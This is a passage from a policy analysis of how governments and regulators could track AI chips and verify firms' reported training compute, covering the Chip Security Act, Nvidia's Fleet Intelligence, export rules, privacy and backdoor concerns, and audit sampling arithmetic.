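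Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports all three measures, told the hearing that any chip leaving the country should have a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to". This matches the aim of the June text, which is to identify only a chip's country, not its building or the job it is running.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, accused Huang of changing sides. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier chip bill, and that Huang now claimed to support it. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. The exchange doesn't settle whether Nvidia now supports the Chip Security Act. *Nvidia Makes Foreign Neoclouds Track GPUs With Fleet Intelligence* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Huang's statement from the announcement, in which he promised to expand safeguards "while working with Congress and the Administration" but did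 not endorse a bill.

### The remote-access rule

Tracking a chip's location doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting it over the internet. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, announced a rule to deal with this, and it took effect three days later. According to Faisal's November article on customer lists, an overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China, and data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

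US export rules already rate chips in points, and the new limit presumably uses the same scale. A chip's rating is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

989 × 16 = 15,824 points

The limit is therefore about 758 H100s. Running at full speed, that many chips would take about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than four years to reach California's 10^26. The example firm's 50,000 chips would be about 66 times the limit.

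The limit is strict, but because it is stated in points, it restricts capacity rather than use. A Chinese customer that leaves 750 H100s idle counts the same as one that keeps them busy all year. Commerce probably chose to limit capacity because a data centre can count the chips it has assigned to a customer, whereas no one can yet reliably measure from outside how much a customer has computed.

To comply, a data centre must know which customer is using which chips and where that customer is headquartered. Neither a signed statement from the chip nor a signal-delay check provides this information. The evidence would have to come from contracts, bills and the cloud company's allocation records. An intermediary registered in a third country could hide the real user.

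Martin reports that Nvidia plans to implement the rule for GPU servers worldwide, and that it particularly affects the company's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. This may also explain why Nvidia would want customer lists, since a chip maker that has to answer for who uses its chips abroad needs to know who the customers are, and the chips can't identify them.

Of the American tracking rules, this one is the most relevant to compute thresholds because it concerns how much computing power a particular firm can obtain. It also shows that a government can do a lot without new hardware if it regulates only capacity.

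### Whether tracking is feasible, and how soon

Nvidia has made tracking a condition of supply, so the Semiconductor Industry Association's view that tracking mandates are "potentially infeasible" now looks weak. Newsroom America summarised Representative Foster's account of what Nvidia told him in private. That account is weaker evidence than Nvidia's conduct, because Foster cosponsored the bill and has an interest in that version of events.

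The June text also makes the association's objection much weaker, because it limits the main requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Commerce therefore could not demand a technique that doesn't yet work. An exporter that can't make signal timing reliable might be able to use audits instead if Commerce agreed. Because Nvidia announced its condition before the Act became law, Commerce can use Fleet Intelligence as an example of what was feasible on that day.

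But the same phrase has a drawback. If a better way to check locations became available in 2027, while Commerce was still writing its rule, the main requirement would not cover it. The new method would have to wait for the later assessments, which could take until 2030 to produce a requirement even if the first one recommended it.

Whether the association is right also depends on what tracking has to achieve. It is clearly feasible to check the chips of a neocloud that has agreed to install the software, but not to find a chip that a smuggler has put on an isolated network. The disagreement may partly be about which of these a mandate is supposed to achieve. The June text requires only a mechanism that can verify whether a chip has been diverted, not one that can find it afterwards.

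Other opponents object both to the chip measures and to putting them in the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave them out and avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Supporters reply that tracking could help exports. The 2025 bill opened by stating that security mechanisms might allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more countries, and the June text still requires Commerce to make recommendations on this. If Commerce loosened controls for chips with tracking, buyers in countries that now face delays might prefer them to chips without it.

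Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aims and disclaims legal expertise, thinks the Act is too slow. Rehman expects AI to become dangerous before some of its deadlines pass, and assumes that industry pressure lengthened them, which is plausible but unproven. The deadlines are upper limits, so Rehman suggests that people press Commerce to act well before them.

Commerce can move faster. The remote-access rule took effect three days after its announcement, under powers the department already had. The June text of the Chip Security Act instead requires a report, public consultation, draft regulations and then a final rule. These steps give engineers a chance to find flaws before millions of chips depend on a mechanism, and some seem worth the time. But a full year seems long for a requirement that some exporters could meet with an inventory.

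Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits and does not require surprise ones, so an owner could prepare for a visit. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. An owner who had sold chips to a smuggler might borrow replacements from another site whose audit was due later. An inspector who recorded each chip's unique identity would notice the borrowed chips, but one who only counted chips would probably miss them. The June text does not specify which method an audit must use.

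## Privacy, trade secrets and the fear of backdoors

People who oppose chip tracking tend to use the word "backdoor" for several different worries. Some fear that the checks will expose trade secrets to a regulator, a chip maker or a rival. Others fear that hackers will use the checking mechanism to break into chips or shut them down. Foreign governments may also object that their data centres would report to an American company subject to American law. A remedy can address one worry without addressing the others. Collecting less data, for example, protects trade secrets but does not stop a hacker from using a remote off-switch.

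### What each signal gives away

| Signal | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|
| Delay check | Roughly where the chip is, and that it was switched on |
| Signed firmware report | Which chip it is and which firmware version it runs |
| Usage counters, once a minute | When jobs started and stopped, how many chips they used and how busy those chips were |
| Detailed traces, many readings a second | Possibly the structure of the model |

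The delay check reveals the least. It gives only a rough position, and the buyer of an export-controlled chip has normally already told the seller where it is going. The position is sensitive for only a few users, such as an allied military with an undisclosed data centre. The June text of the Act would let Commerce accept on-site audits in such cases instead of a signal from the chips.

A firmware report contains nothing about the owner's work, but a list of firmware versions for a whole fleet would show an attacker which machines still have known flaws.

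Usage counters reveal much more. At one reading a minute, the example firm's 67-day run would produce 96,480 readings of each kind from every chip. A rival who obtained them would know when training ended, and so roughly when to expect a new product, as well as how often the firm's chips broke down and how well its engineers kept them busy. If the chips were serving users instead, the readings would rise and fall with demand, and a cloud customer's competitors could see whether its business was growing or shrinking.

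Even the single total that a regulator needs can help a rival estimate a model's size. If a firm reports 10^26 operations for a dense model, dividing by 6 gives the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, about 1.7 × 10^25. A rival who guessed that the firm had trained on 30 trillion tokens would conclude that the model had about 560 billion parameters.

Detailed traces can expose the design more directly. The amount of data that chips exchange at each training step grows with the number of parameters, so the length of a step and the traffic within it are clues to the model's size. Security researchers have recovered model details from chip measurements since at least 2018. In some experiments, they ran a program on the same GPU as a neural network, read the chip's performance counters and inferred the size of the network's layers. In others, they reconstructed the network's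 structure from a processor's electromagnetic emissions or from the traffic between a host and its GPU. Nvidia's confidential mode turns the performance counters off, evidently because the company takes this risk seriously.

Most of these experiments attacked networks far smaller than today's leading models, using a program on the same chip or equipment beside it. They are good evidence against giving a regulator high-frequency traces, but weak evidence that one-minute averages would reveal a model's design, because each average combines many short events.

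CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, responds to the privacy objection by saying that chip operators already track power and temperature, and that power patterns could reveal training schedules. It argues that a 50-mile location check is a small addition to this. That is a fair answer for the delay check, but it doesn't cover the counters. Customers also chose the existing monitoring, and they would have no choice under a legal duty.

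Nvidia's condition for neoclouds outside the US has already blurred this difference by making compulsory what Nvidia called an "optional service" in 2025. A neocloud's customers, whose jobs produce the readings, may not have agreed to anything. On the day of the announcement, Seyfferth (2026) asked in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* what German cloud tenants should clarify about the service.

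Nvidia plans to gather anonymous fault signals from all installed machines to train models that predict failures. It also rents out chips through its cloud service, DGX Cloud, so a neocloud may not like sending Nvidia a minute-by-minute record of how much business it has.

### Whether a required mechanism weakens the chip

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the 2025 version of the Act could create a security risk. Nvidia sells the same chips to American and allied customers as to everyone else, so a hacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism could collect location data from chips in government, military and infrastructure systems. If the mechanism could also change how a chip works, the hacker might disable those systems. Chips already in use would keep the flaw even if Congress later amended the law.

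The Center's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. Each message carried a "Law Enforcement Access Field" that let officials recover the key. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses the same example.

The flaw in the Clipper chip let users evade government access, though it is often described as a way for outsiders to listen in. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, noticed that only a 16-bit checksum protected the field that gave officials access. A user could try random fields until one passed, which would happen about once in 65,536 attempts, and then encrypt calls that officials couldn't read. Clipper is therefore at least as good a warning to regulators who plan to rely on a meter in a firm's building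 as it is to chip owners.

CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison between delay-based location checks and the Clipper chip. It argues that Clipper needed new hardware and gave access to private communications, whereas a delay check could be a software update that reads no data and can't affect the chip's work. The group defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, and notes that a location check would be public. This definition seems too narrow, since people called Clipper a backdoor even though the government had openly announced its access field.

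The risk of a backdoor depends on what an attacker could do after taking over the mechanism completely. With a delay check, the attacker could learn roughly where chips are, or block replies so that honest owners fail the check. With a usage meter, the attacker could learn how busy the chips are. With a licensing system, such as the security blocks that stop working when their allowance runs out, the attacker could halt every chip that depends on it, perhaps just by knocking the licensing server offline. The Center's argument is therefore strong against licensing but much weaker against measurement.

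Measurement software still adds some risk. CAIS Action Fund argues that a software update introduces no new hardware vulnerabilities, but software can have flaws too, and a program that runs on every server is an attractive target. Nvidia describes its Fleet Intelligence agent as read-only, but an attacker could slip a malicious version without that limit into an update.

CAIS Action Fund also writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the June amendment from the House Rules Committee is a little weaker than that. Nothing in it may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or one that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. So the Act would neither require nor forbid a kill switch.

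Commerce would have to assess any later, stronger mechanisms, including their potential to introduce new vulnerabilities, and give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. These duties address much of the Center's objection, if Commerce does the assessments properly.

Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls and rejects controls that manufacturers wire into the chip. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. This rule makes sense for kill switches but not for compute verification, because a regulator can't rely on evidence that the reporting firm controls. Nvidia's own chips already break this rule, since the owner can't change the identity key in the fuses.

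A meter could address most of Nvidia's concern by letting the owner see everything it sent and by having no way to stop the chip. The owner would still have no control over the readings.

### The H20 dispute

In the summer of 2025, China's government acted on the sovereignty objection. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with American export limits so that it could sell to Chinese customers. The Trump administration blocked the chip's sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips in China, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

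By then, American plans to track chips were public. The Chip Security Act was before Congress, and the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, recommended exploring location verification on advanced chips. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material. The regulator referred to the American lawmakers' proposals and cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), contains no technical finding about the H20. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons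 Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the legal grounds were China's laws on network security, data security and personal information.

Nvidia replied that evening that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. Its blog post followed, and Caixin's *Nvidia Denies AI Chip Has Backdoors* (2025) reports that the company issued a Chinese version on 6 August. The state newspaper People's Daily still demanded "convincing security proofs", and Yuyuan Tantian, another state media outlet, alleged that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing says Nvidia’s H20 chips not safe for China* (2025).

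The legal threat was small. Geopolitechs notes that a summons is not a penalty and that the likely fines were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review was the bigger danger. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of it.

Over several weeks, Chinese authorities sent notices urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A day after that article, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in shipments of AI chips to catch diversions to China, a story included in the Hoover Institution's digest *China Urges Firms to Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Ends Ban*. Trackers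 in a shipment are different from backdoors in a chip, but that difference may not have reassured Chinese buyers.

Nobody has published evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, and China had other reasons to steer companies towards domestic chips. The regulator was partly right about tracking, though. Nvidia privately demonstrated location software later that year and now requires neoclouds abroad to use it. Operators knowingly install this software, so it doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial, but buyers had reason to expect tracking.

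The dispute also showed that Nvidia can't easily back up its denial by proving that a closed chip lacks a hidden function. Attestation doesn't help, because it relies on trusting Nvidia, the party under suspicion. A government that rejected the H20 on these grounds would presumably also reject a treaty inspection based on Nvidia's signatures.

### Data that crosses a border

Fleet Intelligence has a similar problem with countries friendly to the United States, because it sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud. Some countries have data-localisation laws, which require certain kinds of data to stay within their borders. These laws vary, and they were probably not written with chip temperatures in mind, but records of which company used which servers could be commercially sensitive.

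The June text would require Commerce's draft regulations to explain how they apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and to be flexible where those laws require it. A local authority could, for example, run the landmark server and send only the result abroad. The verifier would have to trust that authority to be honest, which is a reasonable risk in Germany but not in a country that tolerates smuggling.

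Supporters of the Act tell foreign buyers not to worry about American surveillance. CAIS Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June text would let Commerce set up a register of chips, and if it did, the data would not stay with the companies.

Nvidia itself presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool for US government audits. Its new national security team, which includes former government staff, will work with the American intelligence community. Nothing in Nvidia's announcement suggests that this team will see customers' usage data, but a ministry in Kuala Lumpur choosing chips for a government data centre would be right to ask for a written limit on the team's access.

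Some of these buyers have little choice for now. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, 6 November 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that providers in the region must register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy predicts that such requirements will drive countries to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. CAIS Action Fund predicts that a lack of tracking would push buyers away, because the United States would restrict exports more broadly. The H20 case doesn't settle this, since the buyers' own government pressed them to avoid the chip. The best test will be whether neoclouds outside China accept Nvidia's condition or look elsewhere once rival chips are easier to get.

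### Designs that reveal less, and what they cost in evidence

A firm could protect its secrets by giving the regulator a signed total instead of a trace. The example firm's 96,480 readings per chip would become one number per chip, or one for the whole run. This would hide the firm's schedule and breakdowns, but the regulator would also lose the other readings that could expose a crude forgery.

A regulator could recover some of this by having the firm keep the detailed records and submit a hash of each day's record, so that the firm couldn't rewrite it later undetected. At the end of the run, the regulator would pick ten of the 67 days at random and ask to inspect those records on the firm's premises. If the firm had falsified 13 of the days, the sample would include at least one of them about 90% of the time, though an auditor would still have to recognise the record as false.

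The guarantee processor could reveal even less by outputting only yes or no. Petrie and Aarne want it to check a rule automatically so that developers do not have to show auditors any details of their models.

Yes-or-no answers can still reveal roughly how much compute a firm has used if the regulator may ask as many questions as it likes. If the regulator knows that the total is between 10^25 and 10^27, it could ask whether the total is below 10^26, then raise or lower the limit according to the answer. Seven such questions would narrow the total to a range about 4% wide. The law would therefore need to fix the limits in advance.

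The drawback is that a regulator who gets only a "yes" can't check how the processor reached it. If the processor's code wrongly left out synthetic data, every answer would be wrong and the regulator couldn't tell from the answers. The code therefore has to be open to inspection, as Petrie and Aarne intend. They would also let the processor accept new rules only if enough members of an agreed group approved them. This would stop any one company or government from quietly adding surveillance, though an urgent security fix might have to wait for the same approvals.

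Publishing the source code is the only one of these protections that Nvidia's customers can use today. They can read the Fleet Intelligence agent's code and have the agent write sample output to their own machine to see what it would send. These checks address the suspicion that the agent secretly collects more than Nvidia admits, but they don't reduce what it collects. Open code also makes the agent easier to fake. The guarantee processor would avoid this weakness by keeping its signing key inside the sealed enclosure.

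A neutral party could also hold the detailed data and give the regulator only totals or alerts. Within one country, an accredited auditor could do this under a duty of confidentiality, much as cloud companies already keep their customers' billing records. The regulator would have to trust the auditor's arithmetic or keep the right to send a second auditor to check it. The holder would become an attractive target, since one break-in could expose the schedules of every firm that reports.

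Petrie and Aarne warn that between rival states "there may be no entity that all parties would trust" to see so much of their AI programmes. Under a treaty, the detailed data would therefore probably have to stay in the country that produced it, with inspectors seeing samples on site.

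## From single chips to a firm's total

A compute report covers every chip a firm used, and the largest AI companies use chips from several makers. But the checks described so far are well documented only for Nvidia's chips. The table lists the main data-centre chips in service and what a verifier could get from each. The quantities are estimates of chips delivered by late 2025, except for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation.

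| Chips | Delivered | Signed identity | Attested firmware | Usage counters | Signed usage log | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | 4.3 million | Yes | Yes, but not through Fleet Intelligence | Yes | No | Possible in software |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.5 to 3 million | Yes | Yes, daily | Yes | No | Possible in software |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Only recently shipping | Yes | Yes, daily | Yes | No | Possible in software |
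| AMD Instinct | 0.8 million | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably | None known | Unconfirmed |
| Google TPU | 5.7 million | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably | None known | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably | None known | Unconfirmed |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.25 million | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably | None known | Unconfirmed |

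A chip marked "unconfirmed" may still have the capability. Ansari's comparison of trusted execution environments covers host processors from Intel, AMD and Arm but only one AI chip, the H100. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors only Nvidia hardware. A regulator who receives a report about other chips would have to ask each maker what its chips can sign. The makers presumably all have usage counters, since nobody could run a large cluster without them. "Possible in software" means the chip can sign a fresh random number, which a signal-delay check needs.

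The quantities come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates sales from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. The Trainium2 figure is a later correction. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its ranges span a factor of about two. The data count all chips delivered and ready to install, including any that have never been switched on or that owners have since retired.

These figures are also a year old. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so the world's total has probably more than doubled since late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia had not yet booked any Vera Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July, although it said in its results for that quarter that the chip was in full production.

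Chip counts are a poor guide to capacity. In 8-bit calculations, a Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, while Google's TPU v5e has about a fifth of an H100's. The 5.7 million TPUs had only about half the capacity of the 2.5 million Blackwells. Older chips matter too, because Nvidia has sold about a million A100s and A800s (the Chinese version) since 2022, and that generation had only a proof-of-concept version of attestation.

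### When the reporting firm makes the chips

Attestation is useful because somebody other than the reporting firm holds the keys. A developer that owns H100s can't issue Nvidia certificates or sign Nvidia firmware. Google designs its own chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and would presumably control their keys. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs.

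A firm in this position could pass every check with a false figure:

1. It writes firmware that counts only half of the chip's matrix operations.
2. It signs the firmware, so secure boot accepts it.
3. It publishes the firmware's hash as the correct reference value.
4. The chip reports that hash, and the verifier finds that the two match.

An owner of Nvidia chips would have to defeat secure boot to falsify what the chips report, but a firm that makes its own chips would not. That firm's attestation is therefore only as reliable as its word, and a regulator should give it about as much weight as a signed letter from the company's lawyers.

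The same chip can be good evidence in one firm's report and poor evidence in another's. If Anthropic, a Google cloud customer, reported the compute for a model it trained on rented TPUs, Google's signature would come from an outsider, but Google would be signing the evidence for its own report if it reported the compute for its Gemini models. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, also plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its data on chip owners. Anthropic would then own the machines while Google held the keys, as Nvidia does for the chips it sells.

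More developers are likely to end up in Google's position. By Epoch AI's estimates, chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves made up about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. Meta and Microsoft also make their own chips, though far fewer. In September 2026, Broadcom said it had started shipping OpenAI's first chip (CRN, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

Suppliers can fill part of the gap. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, but Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data. Broadcom and TSMC therefore have their own records of how many TPUs exist, which a regulator could request. The public figure for Trainium2 is not backed by supplier records, because Epoch AI relies mainly on Amazon's disclosures.

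Supplier records give the number of chips but not their utilisation. To check utilisation, the regulator could require chips to run only firmware that has a second signature, from an independent laboratory that has read the code. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for a root of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Outsiders could check these designs for hidden functions. They couldn't tell from the design whether the firm had built the chip to match it, so the laboratory would also need to take some chips apart.

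### What the confirmed facts leave open in the worked example

Suppose the verifier of the 50,000-chip claim has all the evidence that today's H100s can provide. Every chip has signed a fresh statement each day for 67 days, and signal timing has placed them all near the named site. The chips could have done at most about 2.9 × 10^26 operations in that time, but the evidence doesn't rule out a lower total, or zero, because neither check measures use.

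| Utilisation | Total operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No | No |
| 5% | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 35% (claimed) | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, by 0.2% |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 2.9 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Energy readings would narrow the range, but not enough. Without a calibration run, the same energy use could mean 35% or 79% utilisation, so the total could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.3 × 10^26.

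The confirmed facts can still settle one kind of case, where a firm has too few chips to have crossed a threshold. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, a firm would have needed at least about 17,400 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 67 days, and 50,000 would have taken at least 23 days. For the EU threshold, the minimum is about 1,740 chips over 67 days. If the firm might have trained with 8-bit numbers, the regulator should halve these limits. A regulator could use them to clear smaller developers without asking for any usage data, if it knew about all their chips.

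If a firm is above the limits, the regulator needs to know its utilisation, but the only available readings have passed through the firm's own host. The firm has done nothing wrong by exceeding the limits.

### Sampling the usage logs

An inspector can test a usage log by comparing it with something the firm can't edit. For example, the inspector could fit a separate power meter to a server for a day, calibrate it on a stretch of the declared work, and check whether the log matches its readings. The meter has to be in place during the run, because one fitted afterwards would measure a different job.

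Nobody could do this for 50,000 chips, so the inspector would pick some at random. The formula for spot checks on servers applies here too, with f as the share of chips that have false logs and n as the number of chips checked:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of chips with false logs | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

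Fleet size barely affects these numbers, so 300 checks work about as well on five million chips as on 50,000. The regulator may need fewer than 300 for compute reports, because the European Commission already accepts an error of 30%. If all the chips were equally busy, a firm would have to falsify at least 30% of its logs to hide that much compute, and nine checks would probably catch it.

The formula holds only if the inspector samples from all of the firm's chips. Consider a firm with 500,000 chips at ten sites that has falsified 5,000 logs, all at one site. If the inspector draws 300 chips from the full list, the chance of finding a false log is 95%. If the inspector saves on travel by choosing one site at random and checking 300 chips there, the chance is about 10%, because nine of the ten sites have no false logs. A firm that could guess which site the inspector would visit could lower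 the chance to zero by falsifying logs only at other sites.

The inspector may also fail to recognise a false log. If a check exposes a false log with probability q, then f in the formula becomes f × q. With a 1% share of false logs and a test that works half the time, 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection, and reaching 95% again takes about 600. Better tests therefore save a lot of travel, and the inspector should find out how often a test fails before deciding how many checks to make.

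### Chips that are not on the list

Sampling can't find a chip that the firm never declared. Suppose the example firm has another 20,000 H100s in a building it hasn't declared, working on the same model at the same rate. Its true total is then 1.4 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.0 × 10^26. The logs for the declared chips are all accurate, so f is zero and an inspector who checked all 50,000 would find nothing wrong.

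To find undeclared chips, the inspector has to start from something other than the firm's declaration. If the extra 20,000 chips are in the same building as the rest, the inspector can pick machines at random on the data-centre floor and look up their identities in the declaration. Financial auditors do something similar when they pick goods in a warehouse and look for them in the accounts, to check that the accounts are complete. About 29% of the chips in the building would be missing from the declaration, so nine random picks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared chip.

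If the hidden chips are in another building, the inspector has to pick chips to check from the manufacturer's list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. The inspector could pick a hidden H100 because it is still on Nvidia's production list. The 20,000 hidden chips would be about 0.5% of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s delivered, so the inspector would need to check about 650 chips worldwide to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

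Interpreting the failures would be harder. If 2% of owners couldn't produce a chip for innocent reasons, such as poor records or a discarded broken part, a sample of 650 would contain about 13 innocent failures and three hidden chips. The inspectors would have to follow up all 16. Requiring owners to report every chip they scrap or resell would reduce the number of innocent failures.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and covert sites may be hard to detect. It describes locating each chip once, either at the factory or through the owner's declaration and an inspection, then monitoring it with security cameras or on-chip mechanisms. Locating chips at the factory works for new ones, but for the millions already sold, inspectors would have to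 start from the owners' declarations. They would then be relying on self-reported figures again unless they could compare the declarations with sales records.

Registration would also have to happen early in the chip's life. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could divert some parts from the supply chain before anyone adds a guarantee processor to them, and a register that begins at the point of sale would likewise miss chips diverted before then. Customs data offers a partial check. Ansari cites work by Ramli that uses trade records to find intermediary countries through which chips reach restricted buyers, but these records don't show which company ended up with the chips.

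The Chip Security Act's register wouldn't fill this gap because it would exclude chips in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10% in China.

Public estimates are also too rough to reveal a hidden cluster. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million (*Changelog*), a difference 22 times the size of the example firm's whole fleet. Its estimate for Blackwell is about 460,000 chips below Nvidia's own count. Only the seller's ledger is precise enough, and it is normally confidential.

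### Rented chips and runs split among providers

A sales ledger identifies a chip's buyer, who may not be its user. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. A register of owners would credit those chips to SpaceXAI, but their compute belongs in Anthropic's report. The difference is large enough that Epoch AI started a separate dataset in September 2026 to estimate how much compute five leading developers use, rather than how much they own, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

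A regulator that knows who owns the chips still needs cloud companies' records to learn who used them. These records work well when one provider hosts the whole run, but less well when a developer splits it among several. If the example firm rented 12,500 chips from each of four providers, each would bill it for 20.1 million chip-hours. That is less than the 28 million needed to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, so each provider could correctly conclude that the firm hadn't crossed the Californian threshold on that provider's machines. The four bills total 80.4 million chip-hours, but no provider sees the other three.

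Splitting a training run across sites is also becoming easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters by decentralised methods, using machines on different continents connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small, and a split run would probably still be slower for the example firm, but a regulator can't assume that a large model was trained at a single site.

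A regulator could find a firm's total by having every provider report each large customer's chip-hours and adding them up. The rule would need a minimum, so that providers don't have to report every student project, but a firm could try to stay under it by splitting its work among providers. If the minimum were 2.8 million chip-hours, the fewest that could reach the EU threshold on H100s, the example firm would have to split its run among 29 providers. That seems impractical for an ordinary company, which would have to negotiate 29 contracts and connect the machines.

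A developer could more easily rent chips under several names. Ansari therefore lists know-your-customer checks as a useful mechanism. Cloud companies would verify who a customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the chips for, much as banks do. Ansari considers this straightforward for one provider but difficult across several, because a customer can divide its work among companies or countries. Ownership data would let the regulator add up the compute rented by firms with the same parent. It would not help if a friendly company with no ownership link to the developer rented chips on its behalf.

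President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, introduced a US reporting rule based on capacity. It covered clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations a second and networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. Ansari takes the rule as a sign that such reporting is administratively workable, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if firms had reason to cheat. The example firm's cluster peaks at about 4.9 × 10^19 operations a second, less than half the limit. The firm could have trained a model above California's threshold without reporting the cluster, because the limit applied to speed, not to how long a run lasted.

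If the developer also trains on its own chips, the regulator has to add the developer's figures to those from the cloud companies, so the total is only as reliable as the least reliable of these figures.

### Counting the same work twice

Adding up reports from many sources can also overcount compute. If SpaceXAI reported the compute at Colossus 1 as owner and Anthropic reported it as user, a regulator who added the two would count every operation twice. Each further company in a rental chain could add another count, as when a neocloud rents chips to another cloud company, which rents them to a developer. The regulator can prevent this by counting only the final user's hours and using the other reports as a cross-check.

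Each chip's unique identifier helps reveal double counting. A chip can supply at most 24 chip-hours a day, so if the reports for one identifier add up to 30 hours on a single day, at least one of them is wrong. The same check also catches a firm that moves a rack between sites partway through a run and lists it at both. It requires the reports to name individual chips, which ordinary bills may not do.

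The regulator also has to define a chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, but Epoch AI explains that he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. By the usual definition, the figure was 3 million. If a firm reported its number of pieces of silicon and the regulator multiplied that by the speed of a whole package, the firm would seem to have used twice its real compute. This mistake is easy to make in good faith, and attestation could settle it by showing how many identities the firm's machines present.

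The totals for a firm's models can add up to more than the firm's own total, even when every figure is correct. If a developer trains one base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses 10^25 more to make each of three products from it, each product has a total of 9 × 10^25. The three add up to 2.7 × 10^26, although the firm performed only 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The laws concern models, so the regulator needs the total for each product, but only the firm's total should match the chip-hours.

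### Tying chip-hours to a named model

Clusters run software called a scheduler, which assigns chips to jobs and logs when each job started and stopped. If the firm labels every job with the model it was for, the regulator can add up the hours for one model. But the firm writes the labels, so it can label a training job as "safety evaluations", which the Commission's rules exclude.

The regulator can limit this by requiring the firm to account for all of its chip-hours, including idle time and repairs, not only those it assigns to the model. For 50,000 chips over 67 days, the entries have to add up to 80.4 million chip-hours. If the logs covered only 60 million, the other 20.4 million could have supplied up to 7.3 × 10^25 operations at full speed, or 2.5 × 10^25 at the claimed 35%. Either figure is more than twice the EU threshold. The regulator could then sample the entries the firm had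 labelled as excluded work, since false labels there would lower its reported total the most.

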